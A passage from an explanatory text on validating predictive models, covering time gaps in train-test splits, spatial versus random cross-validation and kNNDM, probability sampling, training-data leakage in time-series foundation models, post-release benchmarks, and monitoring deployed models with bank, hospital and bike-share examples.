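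When outcomes take time to arrive, a chronological split also needs a gap between the training and test periods. In *Beyond Churn* (Chopra, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a team at the Royal Bank of Canada predicts whether a customer will move money to another institution within 90 days. For a customer's record dated 31 March, the bank doesn't know the outcome until 29 June. The team trained its model on January to March 2025, left out April to June, and tested it on July to September. If it had tested the model on April, the training outcomes would have included transfers from the test period, which the bank could not have known in April.

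The model's alarms were right 86% of the time and caught 75% of the customers who moved money. These figures may still be slightly too high for later months because Chopra and colleagues split the July to September records at random. They used one half to choose the alarm threshold and the other for the final test, so a customer's July record could be in the first half and their August record in the second. They acknowledge that the two halves are not in chronological order.

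### Why random splits fail on clustered data

Suppose researchers want to map a quantity that rises by one unit per kilometre along a 100 km road. They have measured it at nine points in three clusters: kilometres 9, 10 and 11; 49, 50 and 51; and 89, 90 and 91. Their model copies the value of the nearest measurement, so its error equals the distance to that measurement in kilometres.

| Test | Average error |
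|---|---|
| Hide one point at a time | 1.0 |
| Hide a whole cluster at a time | 38.8 |
| True error along the whole road | 8.0 |

Hiding one point at a time tests the model only one kilometre from a measurement, but most of the road is much farther from any measurement. Splitting the points at random has nearly the same effect, unless a whole cluster lands in one fold. Hiding whole clusters tests the model too far from the measurements, at distances of 38 to 40 km, although no place on the road is more than 19 km from a measurement.

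The choice of validation method also makes a large difference on real maps. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* cites a global map of soil nematodes with an R² of 0.46 under random cross-validation and 0.19 under spatial cross-validation, which holds out whole areas. For a map of forest biomass in central Africa, R² ranged from 0.14 to 0.53 depending on the method.

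### Matching the distances met in prediction

A third approach is to choose the split so that hidden points are about as far from the remaining data as the places where the model will be used. Nearest-neighbour distance matching (NNDM) does this by hiding one point at a time, along with as many of its neighbours as necessary. It has to train a new model for every point, which takes too long for large data sets. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, therefore developed a version with k folds:

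1. Test whether the training points are clustered compared with the places to be predicted. If not, use random folds.
2. Otherwise, group the points into clusters by location. Try up to 100 different numbers of clusters, from k to one per point.
3. For each number, combine the clusters into k folds, placing neighbouring clusters in different folds.
4. Choose the folds whose distances best match those met in prediction.

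To measure the match, let G(r) be the share of prediction locations with a training point within distance r, and G*(r) the share of hidden points with a remaining training point within r. The mismatch is the area between the two curves:

W = ∫ |G*(r) − G(r)| dr

On the road, W is 7.2 km when the researchers hide single points and 30.7 km when they hide whole clusters. W would be 0 for a perfect match, so neither test matches the real task.

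Linnenbrink and colleagues tested the method on an invented outcome for the Iberian Peninsula, with 500 random forests trained on 100 points each. The method's error estimates were reasonably reliable whether the points were regular, random or clustered. Random folds underestimated the error for clustered points, and spatial folds overestimated the error in almost every case. With 4,000 clustered points, choosing the folds and training the models took 1.2 minutes with the method and 4.8 days with NNDM.

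The estimates also tended to be worse when the match was poor. In this first study, W accounted for 60% to 73% of the variation in how far off the estimates were. In a second study, on forest biomass across Europe, it accounted for only 28%, and kNNDM was too optimistic when the points were strongly clustered.

Sometimes no good match exists. On the road, the model has to predict at every distance up to 19 km, but no two measurements are between 2 and 38 km apart. The method also ignores the inputs, so two places 10 km apart count as close even if one is on a mountain. Nowosad, Bonannella and colleagues (2026) say in *Navigating Challenges in Spatial Machine Learning* that it is still unclear whether folds should be based on geographical distance or on differences between inputs.

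For a model series, the main limitation of kNNDM is that it matches the folds to one prediction area. If the operator adds the second city to that area, the folds matched to the first city and the resulting error estimate are out of date. Someone who doesn't know in advance where others will use a model can't use kNNDM.

### The case against spatial cross-validation

In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) oppose judging a map by spatial cross-validation, which holds out whole areas for testing. Its supporters use it to make the test points independent of the training points, but this makes the model extrapolate more than it does in use. In a simulation of forest biomass in the Amazon, spatial cross-validation greatly overestimated the error when the training points were spread at random or nearly so. But the simulation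 also confirmed that random cross-validation underestimates the error when the training points are clustered.

For a finished map, Wadoux and colleagues recommend a probability sample, in which every place has a known chance of selection. Researchers could visit 50 randomly chosen spots along the road, measure the quantity there and compare it with the map. Averaged over many such samples, the measured error equals the map's true error of 8.0, wherever the training points are. Researchers don't need to assume how similar neighbouring places are or decide how to divide the data into folds.

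Their opponents largely agree. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation* accepts that only a probability sample gives an unbiased estimate, and treats all cross-validation as a substitute for when nobody can collect one. The two sides still disagree about how to cross-validate. *Evaluation challenges for geospatial ML* (2023) points out that both can be right, because spatial cross-validation tests whether a model transfers to a new area. This can prevent overoptimism and is the right test for using a model in a second city, but not for judging a map of a region the data already cover.

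A probability sample is less useful for testing a model in a new period than in a new place. The operator could count bikes at randomly chosen places in the second city this month, but it can't take a random sample of next winter's days.

Matched distances don't solve the problem of a new region either. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation* reran the Amazon simulation 100 times for each of four arrangements of training points. The matched folds worked well for three of them. In the fourth, where the whole prediction area was new, both matched and spatial folds gave error estimates that were too low, partly because the new area had unfamiliar inputs. According to the paper, different relationships may also apply in a new region, as in cities A and B.

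### Whether a test set is really unseen

A test in a new place is misleading if the model was already trained on data from that place. This is a particular risk with general-purpose forecasting models, which developers train once on a huge collection of time series and offer for forecasting series of any kind.

Graser (2025), in *Timeseries Foundation Models for Mobility*, ran into this problem with TimeGPT. The first test used a well-known set of hourly bike flows in New York from 2014. Graser concluded that TimeGPT's training data probably included a copy, and turned to the less popular Vienna data described earlier. Both tests used the last ten days of the data, and the errors (root mean square) were as follows:

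| | New York, 1 hour | 12 hours | 24 hours | Vienna, 1 hour | 12 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeGPT | 5.70 | 7.62 | 8.93 | 2.32 | 4.84 | 5.67 |
| AutoARIMA, a classical method | 7.18 | 10.55 | 10.42 | 2.26 | 5.10 | 6.20 |
| Repeat the previous day | 8.93 | 8.93 | 8.93 | 7.87 | 7.87 | 7.87 |
| Past average | 10.78 | 10.78 | 10.78 | 7.04 | 7.04 | 7.04 |

The two cities' errors are not directly comparable, because one city's are measured in trips and the other's in parked bikes. TimeGPT's error in New York was 21% lower than AutoARIMA's at one hour, 28% lower at 12 hours and 14% lower at 24 hours. In Vienna it was 3% higher, 5% lower and 9% lower at the same horizons.

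Leakage could explain why TimeGPT did relatively better in New York, but so could differences between the data sets. For example, the number of parked bikes changes little in an hour, so a simple method is hard to beat. If TimeGPT had memorised the New York series, its day-ahead forecasts should also have been better than repeating the previous day, but they were only as good. The Vienna data had also been online for some time, so leakage may have affected the second test too.

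Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced 401 data sets through 22 published models and found that only 6% had never been used to train or fine-tune any of the models. Copies are hard to find because people rename, rescale and shorten data sets before sharing them. *It's TIME* (2026) adds that a series of numbers is harder for a person to recognise than a text because it has no obvious meaning.

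Leakage can also be indirect. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues describe an experiment on public transport in Madrid in which researchers kept all metro data out of training. The average error in forecasting metro journeys was 248 when the training data included bus, train and road traffic from the test period, and 439 when those series stopped before it. The bike-share operator would make this mistake if it tested the forecaster on held-out stations but trained it on other stations' rides from the same days. The test would then measure how well the model fills gaps in a known period rather than how well it forecasts.

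The benefit of leakage varies widely. The Madrid experiment was close to a worst case, since nearly all the training series resembled the target. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, found at most a small effect in a more typical case. They compared 299 rainfall records found in the training files of Chronos, another forecasting model, with 300 records from similar gauges that were not in those files. After they adjusted for how hard the records were to forecast, any advantage from having seen a record was below about 6%.

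One reason may be that each day of these records probably appeared only about once in Chronos's training. When Yang and colleagues planted exact copies of test data in the training data of six models, five did measurably better on the copied data after 8 to 80 exposures, and the sixth showed no effect even after 320. A popular data set with copies in many collections could reach that many exposures more easily than the records of an obscure rain gauge.

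### Tests on data from after a model's release

The simplest way to rule out direct leakage is to test a model on data created after its release. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) did this in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, testing 13 forecasting methods on data from January 2026 onwards. The six pretrained models did best on five of seven groups of series, including weather and air quality. On Danish electricity, a classical method ranked first, though not clearly ahead of the best pretrained models. On exchange rates, no method was distinguishably better than repeating past values.

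The largest gain was on weekly visits to Wikipedia pages, where the best pretrained model's error was 28% below that of the best classical method. That model belongs to the TimesFM family, which its developers trained largely on older Wikipedia visits. TimesFM models also outranked Chronos models by much more on Wikipedia than elsewhere. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi conclude that a later test set rules out memorising the answers but not familiarity with the subject. Familiarity helps with forecasting Wikipedia visits, but it's a poor reason to expect the same accuracy for bikes.

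Later data can also be easier or harder to forecast for reasons unrelated to leakage. In the rainfall study, records from after the release of Chronos were easier to forecast than older ones from the same network, and the gap was about twice the difference the study was meant to measure. Comparison models can help separate such effects from leakage. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) found that the error of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model, was about 15% higher on data from after June 2024 than on earlier data. The errors of two time-series models whose training data could not have included either period changed by less than 2%. This suggests that the later data were not much harder in general, and that the language model may have been trained on some of the earlier data.

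A test on data from after a model's release is still not a true forecast if researchers run the model once the outcomes are known. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026) makes this distinction for its own test of Nordic electricity forecasts, and keeps a separate log of forecasts issued when most of the outcomes have not yet occurred. Live benchmarks require forecasts to be submitted before the outcomes are known. On *TS-Arena* (2025), a platform for energy forecasts, a model receives the data up to the present and has to submit its forecast before the next value arrives, which can be within 15 minutes. The platform scores the forecast once all the outcomes are in. New rounds start at fixed times each day, even while earlier ones are still running.

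TS-Arena gives new models wide margins of uncertainty, which narrow as the models complete more rounds. This is sensible for a fixed model, but a version that lasts one night never gets past its first round. The bike-share operator can build a long record for the series of versions, as long as it doesn't present that record as a test of tonight's version.

### Checks after release

Once a model is in use in a new context, the developer can monitor it in four ways, and retraining affects each of them:

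| Check | What it detects | What it misses | Effect of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm on inputs | Unfamiliar inputs, at once | A change in P(Y\|X) | New training data become the reference, so slow drift can go unnoticed |
| Accuracy estimate without outcomes | Losses that fit its assumption | All other losses | The new version needs its own test results and confidence check |
| Delayed outcomes | Any loss of accuracy, whatever the cause | Losses more recent than the delay | The results describe a version no longer in use |
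| Repeated local validation | Poor performance at one site | Changes between validations, and problems in small groups | The site has to test the new version again |

Keeping an input alarm's reference fixed between reviews, as with the operational design domain, prevents this. The developer can also compare new data with the latest training data to see whether the current version is likely to be unreliable on the new data.

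Delayed outcomes are the most trustworthy evidence but easy to misread. If the bank retrained its model every night, the outcomes that arrived today would be for the version from 90 days ago. The bank could test today's version on the old records instead, but only on those it had kept out of training.

Outcomes also arrive in a biased order. The bank learns of a transfer on the day it happens, but can't be sure that a customer made none until the 90 days are over. Thirty days after a prediction, every known outcome is a transfer. If the bank counted only those cases, every alarm would look correct. It should wait to score the predictions made on a given date until it knows all their outcomes.

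Some medical researchers propose **repeated local validation**, in which every hospital tests a model on its own patients before using it and again at regular intervals. Developers of medical models often test them once on data from another hospital and treat success as evidence that they work in general. The researchers argue that a single outside test can't show this, because hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and record-keeping, and all of these change.

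This fits the argument about cities A and B, since only outcomes from the new place can show which one it is. But a single site has few cases. Suppose a hospital tests the ward monitor on 40 local deteriorations and it warns of 34, or 85%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 93%, so the monitor's true rate could be well below the required 85%. A small hospital might need years to collect enough cases to estimate the rate separately for patients over 80.

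Nightly retraining makes this worse. If the 40 cases took four months to collect, about 120 versions of the model produced the warnings. The hospital can compare versions directly by storing the cases and running each new version on them, but the company must then keep these patients out of its training data. Warnings also affect outcomes. If a nurse responds to a warning and the patient recovers, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records, so the hospital should ideally collect its test cases while the monitor runs without showing its warnings to staff.

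The bike-share operator could begin in the second city with a silent trial too. For 28 days, the forecaster makes forecasts for 150 stations while the vans follow a fixed timetable. This gives 4,200 errors, but the stations share each day's weather, so it is safer to treat the trial as 28 results. If the daily average error has a mean of 7.5 bikes and a standard deviation of 3, the 95% confidence interval is about

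7.5 ± 2.05 × 3/√28 = 7.5 ± 1.2

or 6.3 to 8.7 bikes, which is below the operator's limit of 9. Dispatchers could then start using the forecasts, with a range statement that covers that season only. If the operator later adds the second city's rides to the training data, it has to test the new version in both cities, because the change could also make the forecasts worse at home.
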